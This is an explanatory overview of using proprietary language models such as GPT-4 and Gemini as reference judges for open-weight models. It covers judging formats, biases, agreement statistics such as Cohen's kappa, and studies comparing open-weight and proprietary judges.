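# Proprietary AI models as the reference standard for judging open-weight models: what their agreement does and does not show

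## What does it mean to use a proprietary model as the reference for judging other models?

Much of what large language models write has no single correct form. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot assess whether a summary is clear or a letter is polite, and paying people to read thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. Many researchers and developers therefore prompt another language model, called a judge, to grade or compare the outputs.

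The judge is often a commercial model from the GPT, Gemini or Claude series, while the outputs it judges come from models that anyone can download. Many evaluations also treat the commercial model's verdicts as correct. A judge used this way is an oracle, a term that describes its role and does not imply that it is always right. Usage varies between papers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reserves "oracle" for an unattainable judge that never errs and calls its reference models "golden verifiers". *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) uses "oracle" both for a program that has the correct answers and for two large reference models.

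### Proprietary and open-weight models

A proprietary model runs on its owner's computers, and everyone else uses it through a website or a programming interface, sending text in and getting text back. The owner of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download, run, study and modify the model, as Stanford HAI's *What is an Open-Weight Model?* explains. The two kinds differ in what outsiders can access, so one company can make both. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its GPT models and also gives away the weights of its gpt-oss series.

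People who run an open-weight judge on their own machines do not have to share their data with its developer, an advantage that the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes for open-weight models in general. A downloaded judge also stays the same, while the owner of a proprietary judge can update or retire it between two evaluations.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge is usually an ordinary chat model with a special prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set out the forms that much later work follows. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains instructions, the user's question and two answers marked A and B. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. In pointwise judging, the judge receives one answer and returns a score, from 1 to 10 in that paper. Other evaluations use a five-point scale,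 or a yes or no for each requirement, such as whether a reply kept up the persona of a tour guide. A script then extracts the letter or number from the judge's reply.

Either form can include a reference answer, a known or supposedly correct solution that the judge may consult. (A reference answer is text inside the prompt, not a reference model.) An example in Zheng and colleagues' appendix shows why it helps. The question asks for the total price of five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three of a history book at $30 each and two of a philosophy book at $45 each. Answer A is $115 and answer B is $295, but the correct total is $280. Without a reference answer, GPT-4 judged B correct. It calculated the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it answered $280.

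Zheng and colleagues tested a way to reduce GPT-4's grading errors on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt as a reference answer, the failures fell to 3 of 20. But because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers itself, they were not guaranteed to be right.

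*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) uses a firmer reference, answers that a program computes from a database of 45,441 device records. Its 755 questions concern solar-cell measurements, and judges marked 4,530 model-written replies as correct or incorrect. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right mark 99.4% of the time when the prompt included the computed answer, and 84.9% when it included only the question and the reply. Without the computed answer, the open-weight Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 55.2%.

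Features unrelated to quality can also sway a verdict. Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer output regardless of its content. Family preference is a tendency to favour outputs or verdicts from models that share the judge's maker or lineage.

### Scoring the outputs, or supplying the answer key

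A proprietary reference model can score other models' outputs, or its verdicts can serve as the answer key in a test of other judges. The bookstore question can illustrate both uses.

An evaluator can use the oracle as a scorer to measure how well open-weight models answer questions. Suppose one model answers $115 and another answers $295, which is wrong. If the oracle picks the second answer, the second model gets the win. The evaluator ranks the models by their wins over several hundred questions, so any mistake by the oracle affects their scores.

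In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a person labelled one run of every configuration in a test of geographic reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 labelled the same run, matched the person on 85.0% of items, and then labelled all ten runs. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 scores replies from several makers' models, including OpenAI's. *AgentAbstain* checked whether GPT-5.4 favours models from its own maker by repeating the scoring with two judges from other makers. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% with GPT-5.4 as judge, 51.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% with the open-weight GLM-5, so its scores show no sign of favouritism.

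When the oracle serves as the answer key, the evaluator is testing another judge, here a small open-weight model. The evaluator gives this candidate the same question and the same two answers, then compares its verdict with the oracle's. It no longer matters who wrote the answers, $115 and $295. If the candidate picks B, as the oracle did, it scores a point. If it calculates the correct total, $280, and returns a tie because both answers are wrong, it loses a point. The oracle's choice of B may be defensible in a pairwise comparison, since $295 is closer to $280, but closeness is no defense when the question is pointwise, such as "is $295 correct?" The oracle marks the answer correct, and a candidate that rightly marks it incorrect is scored as wrong.

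*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) ran a test of this kind on chart reading. Thirteen open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters judged answers and captions from two proprietary models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Their judgments were compared with about 100,000 verdicts by GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B. LLaVA-Critic-70B is itself open-weight, so a reference model need not be proprietary, though it usually is.

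The two uses are easy to confuse because some studies use the same verdicts for both. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o compare the outputs of 15 models, most of them open-weight, with a baseline's outputs and ranked the models by win rate. They then used GPT-4o's verdicts as the ground truth for testing the same 15 models as judges, after discarding every pair for which the verdict changed when the order of the outputs was swapped. This removed 58.3% of the items from one question set and 50.7% from the other, so the ground truth covers only cases where GPT-4o was at least consistent. Plesner and colleagues likewise use Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both to score trained open-weight models and to assess the cheaper judges that supplied the training signal.

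### How to compare two sets of verdicts

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two judges can agree often without having much in common. If both pass nearly everything, they will coincide on most items whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o stands for the share of items on which the two judges actually agree, and p_e for the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

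Suppose two judges each pass 90% of 200 items and agree on 85% of them. The counts must then be these:

| | Second judge passes | Second judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge passes | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| First judge fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

If the verdicts were unrelated, both judges would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e is 82%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. It is low because the judges mostly failed different outputs. In the table, each judge failed 20 outputs, but only 5 were the same, compared with the 2 expected by chance.

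In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B check the same replies against lists of requirements. Any two models agreed on 94–96% of items. But about 90% of items pass under any of the three, so two models would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

The same percentage agreement can give very different values of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depending on the balance of the labels. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes cases in which 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when the labels are evenly split and 0.32 when most items fall under one label. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares 21 judges with human votes and reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions, corresponds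 to a kappa of about 0.48. Label balance may not explain all of that drop, because the percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. Kappa can also mislead when labels are very lopsided, falling below zero even though two raters agree on 90% of items, so it is best read alongside the raw percentage.

Sometimes the evaluator cares less about single verdicts than about which models rank higher. Rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version is calculated from the differences between each model's two ranks. Kendall's is the number of pairs of models that both orderings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so if two orderings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, Kendall's correlation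 is (14 − 1) / 15, or about 0.87.

Judges can rank models in nearly the same order even when they disagree on individual answers. The three judges of Xu and colleagues ordered 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.97, although a model's score differed by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024; a different paper from the chart study) found that the small open-weight Mistral 7B ranked nine models nearly as people did, with a correlation of 0.98, even though its agreement with them on single answers was mediocre. This can happen because a judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change their order, and scattered errors tend to average out over many items.

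Pointwise scores can also be compared by mean score distance, the average absolute difference between two judges' ratings. If one judge gives two answers a 4 and a 2 and the other gives them a 5 and a 2, the distance is 0.5. The measure does not show direction, so a judge that always scores one point too high gets the same distance as a judge that scores one point too high half the time and one point too low the other half. Laskar and colleagues, who use a scale from 1 to 5, enter a distance of 5 whenever a candidate's reply is unreadable. The largest possible distance between two real scores is 4, so a very high average can simply mean broken formatting.

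### Agreement and accuracy

All of these formulas compare two columns of verdicts. The source of the second column doesn't change the arithmetic, but it does change what the result means. Accuracy is the share of items on which a judge's verdict matches ground truth, meaning a label fixed independently of the judges by a program, a verified answer or a specified human procedure. The 84.9% that Claude Opus 5.5 reached on the solar-cell questions is an accuracy in this sense, but a judge that rejected every reply would have scored 79.6%, because only 20.4% of the replies were correct. Kappa for Opus was 0.56. When the question is which of two outputs people prefer, the ground truth normally comes from human annotators, and *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) defines a judge's accuracy as the share of pairs on which it picks the output they preferred.

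Papers sometimes use "accuracy" for agreement with a reference model. In the main results of the chart study by Laskar and colleagues, "judgment accuracy" is the rate at which a candidate matched GPT-4o or LLaVA-Critic-70B. Plesner and colleagues also report "accuracy" against their golden verifiers, but they state that agreement with those models is not correctness. Statisticians who study human raters have separate terms for agreement and correctness. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement with another rater is often called reliability.

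In the bookstore case, a candidate judge that accepts $295 as correct agrees with GPT-4, and both are wrong. Agreement with an oracle is evidence of accuracy only with further assumptions about how often the oracle is right on items of that kind and whether the candidate tends to make mistakes on the same items.

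## Why did GPT-4, and later Gemini, become the usual reference?

The practice dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences on more than 80% of comparisons. Papers on quite different tasks have since cited that figure when introducing a model as judge. GPT-4 then became the fixed opponent on two popular benchmarks, and developers trained open-weight judges on its verdicts.

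### The study behind the 80% figure

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up, such as a request to rewrite a travel blog post so that each sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and the open-weight Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. For a less controlled test, Zheng and colleagues also drew 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

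On the first-turn answers in MT-Bench, GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person picked the same winner 85% of the time, and two people did so 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, and GPT-4's also excludes cases in which its verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Including ties, and counting GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts as ties, lowers agreement to 66% for GPT-4 and a person and 63% for two people. According to the paper, two random judges would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. Using those values as chance agreement gives a kappa between GPT-4 and a person of 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. The second value is close to the kappa that Norman and colleagues report for MT-Bench.

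GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which is a fair reason to use it in place of one more voter. But the voters themselves differed on more than a third of the items, so this agreement is a much weaker reason to treat GPT-4's judgments as the correct answers.

The 85% is also an average over easy and hard pairs. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were of similar strength and rose to nearly 100% when one was far better. For an evaluator ranking two similar open-weight models, agreement is probably closer to 70%.

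When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's judgment. Labellers found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. We can't tell from this experiment whether they were responding to a point they had missed or just to the fluency of GPT-4's explanation.

The case for GPT-4 over other models rested mostly on its steadiness. Its firm verdicts on Chatbot Arena matched the crowd's only slightly more often than the other judges' did, at 87% against 84% for Claude-v1 and 83% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 gave far more firm verdicts. In a test with two very similar answers, it kept its verdict after the answers swapped positions 65.0% of the time, against 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1. Another test used 23 answers padded with reworded copies of their own lists. The padding fooled GPT-4 in 8.7% of cases and each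 of the other two in 91.3%. These results gave anyone choosing among the three judges in 2023 good reason to choose GPT-4. Apart from a preliminary experiment with a fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, the study did not test an open-weight judge.

### GPT-4 as judge, opponent and teacher

AlpacaEval, a leaderboard and software package by Stanford researchers, made the method routine. A model answers 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The model's win rate is the average preference for its answers over the baseline's. The first baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge, so the judge compares other models' answers with its own.

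The win rate turned out to be easy to manipulate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or with as much detail as possible, and its win rate moved from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's preference for model *m* over baseline *b* on instruction *x*:

P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

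The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and *s* is the standard deviation of such differences. The third accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. Setting Δ to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting predictions gives the corrected win rate. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally moved up, and the largest falls were among open-weight models. This is consistent with Dubois and colleagues' suspicion that some open-weight models had benefited from the judge's bias toward long answers.

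Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), uses GPT-4 in even more ways. GPT-4 Turbo helped to pick its 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 written by Chatbot Arena visitors. Each new model answers these prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 version twice, swapping the order in which the two appear. The 1,000 verdicts for each model cost about $20.

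The same paper helps explain how Gemini became a reference too. Li and colleagues had four judges rank 20 models and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a Spearman correlation of 0.95, GPT-4 Turbo 0.93 and Claude 3 Opus 0.77, while Llama-3-70B, the only open-weight judge, came last at 0.71. On a stricter measure, which credits a judge only when it separates two models with confidence and in the right order, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.9% and Gemini 84.8%. Combining the two gave better results on both measures than using either alone. By 2024, then, there was evidence for using Gemini as a second proprietary judge.

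Developers who wanted an open-weight judge often trained one to imitate GPT-4. *JudgeLM* (2023) likens its method to knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 supplied both the training and test labels for JudgeLM and Prometheus, another open judge. It concludes that fine-tuned judges are not a general substitute for GPT-4.

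When a test set's labels come from GPT-4, agreement with them cannot show that a student model has become more accurate than GPT-4. *JudgeLM* reports that its student surpassed GPT-4 on the paper's own validation set, but on measures such as consistency rather than agreement with GPT-4. The student also beat GPT-4 on the PandaLM test set, which is stronger evidence because that set has human labels. *Prometheus* (2023) used both human judgments and GPT-4 as references. The model's scores correlated with human scores about as well as GPT-4's did, and its written feedback won 58.62% of comparisons with GPT-4's. The paper also presents the model's close match to GPT-4 as a merit in itself.

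*OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) points out that the judges Themis, TIGERScore and InstructScore also depend on proprietary models to generate, filter or label their training data. Anyone can download such a judge, but rebuilding it or adapting it to a new task still requires the proprietary model. The judge may also inherit the proprietary model's errors.

### From chat preferences to other criteria

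MT-Bench measures which of two chat answers people prefer overall. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single metric combines accuracy, relevance and creativity, and that their study largely neglects safety. Papers that cite the study tend to omit these limits. Laddha and colleagues, who mainly study whether answers to mathematics and science questions are correct, write that the 2023 study "established GPT-4 as a reliable proxy for human evaluation". *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback* (2024) cites the 80% figure when it introduces GPT-4 as a judge of feedback to students, though it adds that nobody had explicitly studied how well GPT-4 does that job.

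Sometimes researchers check the new use only against other models. GPT-4 Turbo filtered the prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto by rating them for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge. Li and colleagues tested these ratings on 200 prompts against labels they called "ground truth", which were majority votes of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with no human labels involved. GPT-4 Turbo matched 85.6% of the majority votes.

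The result does not necessarily apply to other judges either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that neither MT-Bench nor G-Eval, another early method built on GPT-4, directly shows that smaller local models judge reliably.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested how well the finding generalizes. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, contains 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already labelled for properties ranging from grammar and coherence to toxicity. Eleven models labelled the same items, mostly with the instructions the human annotators had received. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following comparisons, 0.05 on categorical ratings of one set of conversations, and −0.24 on a set of safety judgments. People also agree poorly on that last set (the estimated ceiling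 is 0.27), but a negative kappa means that GPT-4o agreed with them less than chance would predict. All the models also matched people less well on machine-written text, which a judge of other models has to read, than on human-written text.

Even on chat preferences, a newer judge has matched human choices less often. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged pairs of replies on which users had voted. It picked the same winner as the user 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times, so the two agreed on about 68% of the pairs for which both named a winner. The figure for GPT-4 in 2023 was 87%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2023 study ran each pair in both orders and discarded verdicts that changed with the order, whereas GPT-4.1 saw each pair once, in random order, and called only 4.25% of them ties. The models compared in the 2025 study were probably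 also closer in quality.

### Reasons for and against a proprietary judge

Cost is the reason evaluators give most often, and against human labels it holds up. AlpacaEval compared judges on about 650 instructions, each with votes from four people:

| Judge | Match with the human majority | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Time per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
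| Llama-3-70B (open-weight) | 67.5% | $0.40 | 3.5 minutes |
| One person | 65.7% | $300 | 10 hours |
| Always choose the longer answer | 62.2% | $0 | none |

The open-weight judge cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-4 and scored 1.7 points lower. Cost is therefore a reason to use a model instead of people, but not much of a reason to choose a proprietary one. The last row shows how little judgment it can take to get percentages like these.

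GPT-4's lead over a single person also needs careful interpretation, because one person's vote is noisy and asking more people brings the result closer to the majority. Taking the most common of four GPT-4 verdicts only slightly reduces its disagreement with the human majority, from 30.8% of items to 28.4%.

Comparability with earlier papers is a weaker reason to choose the usual judge than it seems. Win rates can be compared only when they come from the same judge and the same baseline. On the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3%. After GPT-4 Turbo became the judge and baseline, the model listed as GPT-4 scored 23.6% in the table that Dubois and colleagues published. The owner of a proprietary judge can also retrain or retire it, which Bavaresco and colleagues warn can make later comparisons invalid or impossible. Kartáč and colleagues add that some changes are not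 transparent.

Proprietary models are easier to use as judges for anyone without suitable hardware. AlpacaEval installs with one command, needs only a key for OpenAI's service, and takes less than three minutes and $10 to run. Kartáč and colleagues needed two graphics processors with 48 GB of memory each for their open-weight judges. But using a company's service can also make judging harder. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges, largely on harmful or sensitive replies. They had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked the texts the models were supposed to judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro made so many small formatting errors, such as missing brackets, that they had to make the script that read its verdicts less strict.

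Laddha and colleagues also list privacy as a risk. If the texts to be judged are patient records or unreleased code, privacy can rule out a proprietary judge, however accurate it is.

There is also a conflict of interest, because the judge's owner may sell models that compete with those under test. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT models ranked slightly higher on average than human voters placed them, and Claude models ranked lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the effect. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, though they had too little data to call it self-preference. None of this suggests that a company tuned its judge to win, but the conflict of interest remains.

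### Has the capability gap closed?

The best argument for using GPT-4 as the reference was its capability. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues found that only the best and largest of thirteen judges aligned reasonably well with people. In JUDGE-BENCH, the gap between GPT-4o and the best open-weight models was already small. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B had the same average kappa on categorical labels, 0.28. On graded labels, GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, 0.50, followed by Mixtral-8x22B with 0.44. Gemini 1.5 was slightly behind the best open-weight models on both. GPT-4o and Gemini were the best judges of acceptability and verbosity, while two Mixtral models were the best judges of coherence and consistency. These differences led Bavaresco and colleagues to question the habit of using one GPT model for everything.

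A year later the order had partly reversed. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study, tested 43 open-weight and 11 proprietary judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained annotators and each judge compared every answer with a known correct one and marked it right, partly right or wrong. To reach the top tier, a judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, which 36 judges achieved. Its average kappa with the annotators then had to be no more than one standard deviation below the average kappa among the annotators themselves. The z-score in the table is the difference between these two averages, in standard deviations.

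| Judge | Type | Kappa with annotators | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | open-weight | 0.813 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4.5 | proprietary | 0.806 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | open-weight | 0.798 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | 0.768 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.728 | −1.55 |
| GPT-4 | proprietary | 0.723 | −1.73 |
| GPT-5-chat | proprietary | 0.720 | −1.85 |

Twenty-seven judges passed, 22 of them open-weight and five proprietary. The four that agreed with the annotators unusually well, with z-scores above 1, were all open-weight. GPT-4, the first model to be commonly used as the reference, was not in the top tier, and neither was the much newer GPT-5-chat.

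The cutoff is somewhat doubtful, though, because its standard deviation comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. If the limit were 1.96 instead of 1, six more judges would pass, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat. It is safer to compare the kappas themselves, and GPT-4's is about 0.09 lower than Mixtral-8x22B's.

Laddha and colleagues tested smaller judges, 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two other models answered questions from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and a program determined which answers were correct, so the judges' accuracy could be measured directly. Each judge made 64,824 judgments in each setting. The best, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time with a verdict of at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.22%. These accuracies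 need a baseline. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the two answering models were right 95.45% and 82.49% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored about 89% there. The top judges scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The study shows that small judges can do this work, but it included no proprietary judge, so it doesn't show whether they do it as well as the best large ones.

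In both studies the judge could see the correct answer, which makes the task much easier. When Han, Zhou and Yuan removed the answer in their solar-cell study, Qwen3-14B lost more than twice as much accuracy as Claude Opus 5.5. The gap has closed where a reference answer exists, but a strong proprietary model can still be far ahead of a small open-weight one when the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

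Larger open-weight judges, or several together, do better without such help. Kartáč and colleagues averaged the scores that five open-weight models gave summaries for faithfulness to their sources. The average correlated with human ratings at 0.68, against 0.64 for GPT-4. Biskupski and Kleber found strong agreement with their human labels for GPT-4o, several open-weight models of 32 billion parameters or more, and a few smaller ones, although a single annotator wrote all 534 labels. In the 21-judge comparison by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o scores lower than several open-weight judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH).

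Specialised judges now also compete on chat preferences, the original use. Arena, which collects live human votes on models' replies, trained a scoring model on millions of those votes. It predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Training on Arena's votes gives the model an advantage in predicting what Arena's voters prefer, but that advantage is useful to an evaluator who wants to know what such voters prefer.

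Proprietary models still lead in general ability in late 2026. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Such rankings are a poor guide to how well a model judges, since GPT-5-chat placed behind Llama-3.1-70B in *Judge's Verdict*.

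Recent papers have mostly replaced GPT-4 with its successors and rivals, such as GPT-5.4 in *AgentAbstain* and the trio of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, that Plesner and colleagues use. When Laddha and colleagues had their small judges score MT-Bench conversations, they used only open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, as oracles. Phi-4, the most accurate judge on the questions with known answers, fell to ninth place on these conversations, with a correlation of 0.21. Without human scores for the same conversations, we can't tell how much of that drop comes from Phi-4's errors and how much from the oracles'.

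## How are open-weight judges tested against proprietary ones, and what did the tests find?

Researchers who want an open-weight judge often pick the candidate that agrees best with a proprietary model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models' internal states, is a typical case. The researchers needed a judge they could run cheaply on their own machines, and they chose Qwen3-32B because its scores correlated at 0.878 with GPT-4.1-mini's and 0.881 with those of the larger open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

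The result of such a test depends partly on less visible choices, such as how to handle a reply the script can't read or a verdict that changes when the two answers swap places.

### Thirteen small judges on charts

In the chart study by Laskar and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku wrote answers and captions for charts from two datasets. OpenCQA has about 1,100 questions that call for an explanation rather than a number. VisText has about 1,200 test captions on a chart's construction, such as its type and axis labels, and another 1,200 on its statistics and trends (L2/L3 captions).

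In a pairwise trial, the candidate received the chart and both models' answers. It was prompted to act as a human evaluator and choose the better answer, or a tie, on a criterion such as factual correctness, informativeness or relevance. Some prompts also included the dataset's own answer. The candidate had to give its choice and an explanation in JSON. A script then compared the choice separately with GPT-4o's verdict and LLaVA-Critic-70B's.

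The table covers seven of the 13 candidates. "Readable" is the share of replies in the required format across all datasets. The last column is accuracy on a separate, human-labeled test of instruction following.

| Candidate | Agreement with GPT-4o, trend captions | Agreement with LLaVA-Critic-70B, trend captions | Readable | Accuracy, instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 69.7% | 81.4% | 95.9% | 54.0% |
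| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.6% | 70.3% | 98.6% | 87.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 69.0% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 45.5% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 66.7% | 83.4% | 98.9% | 27.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 46.1% | 39.2% | 98.9% | 93.5% |
| Idefics-9B | 24.1% | 24.4% | 35.0% | 20.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Which model ranks first depends on the oracle. Under GPT-4o, InternLM-XComposer is first, Qwen2-VL second and LLaVA-Critic-7B third. Under LLaVA-Critic-70B, LLaVA-Critic-7B, a smaller model from the same family, leads by 1.7 points, while InternLM-XComposer falls to third and Qwen2-VL to fifth. InternLM-XComposer's lead under GPT-4o is only 0.7 points, or about eight captions in 1,200, so a new sample could easily reverse it.

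Family preference could explain some of these results, but not all of them. LLaVA-Critic-7B also came first under both oracles on the OpenCQA answers and on the construction captions. On the construction captions, it agreed more with GPT-4o (82.8%) than with the oracle from its own family (75.3%).

Some of the low scores have little to do with judgment. When the script could not read a reply, Laskar and colleagues counted it as wrong, so the published figure is a product:

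published agreement = share of readable replies × agreement on the readable replies

PaliGemma scored 0% because it never produced a usable reply, so we don't know which captions it would have preferred. Idefics averaged 21.8% agreement across the three sets of items and both oracles, and 35.0% of its replies were readable. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that it agreed with the oracles on about 62% of its readable replies. The same calculation gives about 52% for Janus-Pro-7B, whose published average was 49.9%. These are rough estimates, because the readable share also covers the pointwise prompts, but they would put Idefics ahead of Janus-Pro-7B, even though the latter's published average is more than twice as high. Counting unreadable replies as failures makes sense for someone who wants to use a judge as it is, but a test of whether it judges as GPT-4o does should report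 the readable share and the agreement on readable replies separately.

Position bias can inflate measured agreement. LLaVA-Next agreed with the oracles on about 75% of pairs, but it changed its decision on 77.0% when the answers were swapped. When a judge changes its decision, at most one of its two choices can match a fixed reference verdict, so LLaVA-Next's agreement over both orders could not exceed 0.77 × 0.5 + 0.23, or about 62%. The published 75% therefore probably reflects a single order, in which the answer the oracles chose often happened to be in the position LLaVA-Next chose more often.

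The measure of length bias also misses any bias that a candidate shares with the oracle. Laskar and colleagues checked whether a candidate's wrong choices tended to be the longer answers, counting a choice as wrong if it differed from the oracle's. LLaVA-Critic-7B had the highest bias on this measure, 76.4%. But if a candidate and the oracle both choose an answer because it is longer, the choice counts as correct and is left out of the calculation.

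Only the study's instruction-following test measures accuracy on pairwise choices. For 400 charts, the researchers wrote detailed instructions on format, length and structure, then prepared one response that followed them and one with similar content that ignored them, so the correct choice was known in advance. LLaVA-Critic-7B, the best candidate by agreement, chose correctly 45.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. mPLUG-Owl3, which agreed with the oracles on well under half of the trend captions, reached 93.5%. Many candidates formatted their replies incorrectly, so the researchers loosened the script that parsed them, but low scores may still include some unreadable replies. The results show that the candidate with the highest agreement can still fail at a judging task that the agreement test left out. They don't prove that the agreement scores on captions were misleading,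 because judging whether a response follows instructions is a different skill from judging whether it is factually correct.

Laskar and colleagues also checked the two oracles against two human annotators, both authors of the paper, who rated 100 responses on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators' ratings differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81 points on average and from GPT-4o's by 0.93. That gap would disappear if GPT-4o's ratings were one point closer to the annotators' on just 12 responses. The check also used ratings of individual responses, while most of the headline results concern choices between two answers. It gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4o was the better oracle, but it is far too small to show that LLaVA-Critic-70B was.

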